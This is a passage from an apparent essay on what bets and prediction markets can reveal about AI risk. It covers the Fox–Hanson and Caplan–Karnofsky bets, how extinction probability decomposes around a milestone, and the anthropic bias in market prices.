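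At these 4:1 odds, the two sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill's side should want slightly better odds, because they would receive their winnings when everyone was richer. With log utility and a 15% rise in their own consumption, their break-even chance is about 22%. The adjustment would be much larger for a bet on decades of such growth.

Fox and Hanson made a bet about which kind of human-level AI would come to dominate first, with stakes that remove time preference. The loser must pay whatever $3,000 invested in a fund similar to the S&P 500 has become by then. Neither gives up the market return by waiting, so the terms do not depend on guessing future interest rates. But they agreed to cancel the bet if its terms no longer make sense when the time comes.

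None of these bets is about extinction. To get from a milestone to extinction, an analyst needs

P(extinction) = P(milestone) × P(extinction if it happens) + P(no milestone) × P(extinction if it doesn't).

A betting market can provide the probability of the milestone, but the analyst has to supply the risk of extinction with and without it. Suppose the milestone has a 20% chance, and the risk without it is 1%. Her total risk is then 2.8% if she thinks the risk with the milestone is 10%, and 10.8% if she thinks it is 50%. The market price is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help her estimate the risk with the milestone, which is what people who worry about AI disagree on.

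A single bet can also combine good and bad outcomes. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky wins, for $5,000, if the world economy changes dramatically enough by the end of 2044. The bet covers both good and bad changes, and Karnofsky was undecided about which to expect. Better odds for Karnofsky would therefore not show that anyone had become more afraid.

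The risk of extinction can distort the price of a bet on a dangerous milestone. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* explains that traders care only about futures in which somebody is left to settle the bet. Suppose the milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and the chance that everyone dies before the bet settles is 40% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Survivors would see the milestone in 30% of possible futures and no milestone in 45%, so a contract that pays $1 if it happens should cost 0.30 / 0.75, or 40 cents. An analyst who read that price as a probability would underestimate the milestone by ten percentage points, and the error would be larger for more dangerous milestones. Contracts that pay as soon as the milestone occurs would largely avoid this problem, provided that winners had time to collect.
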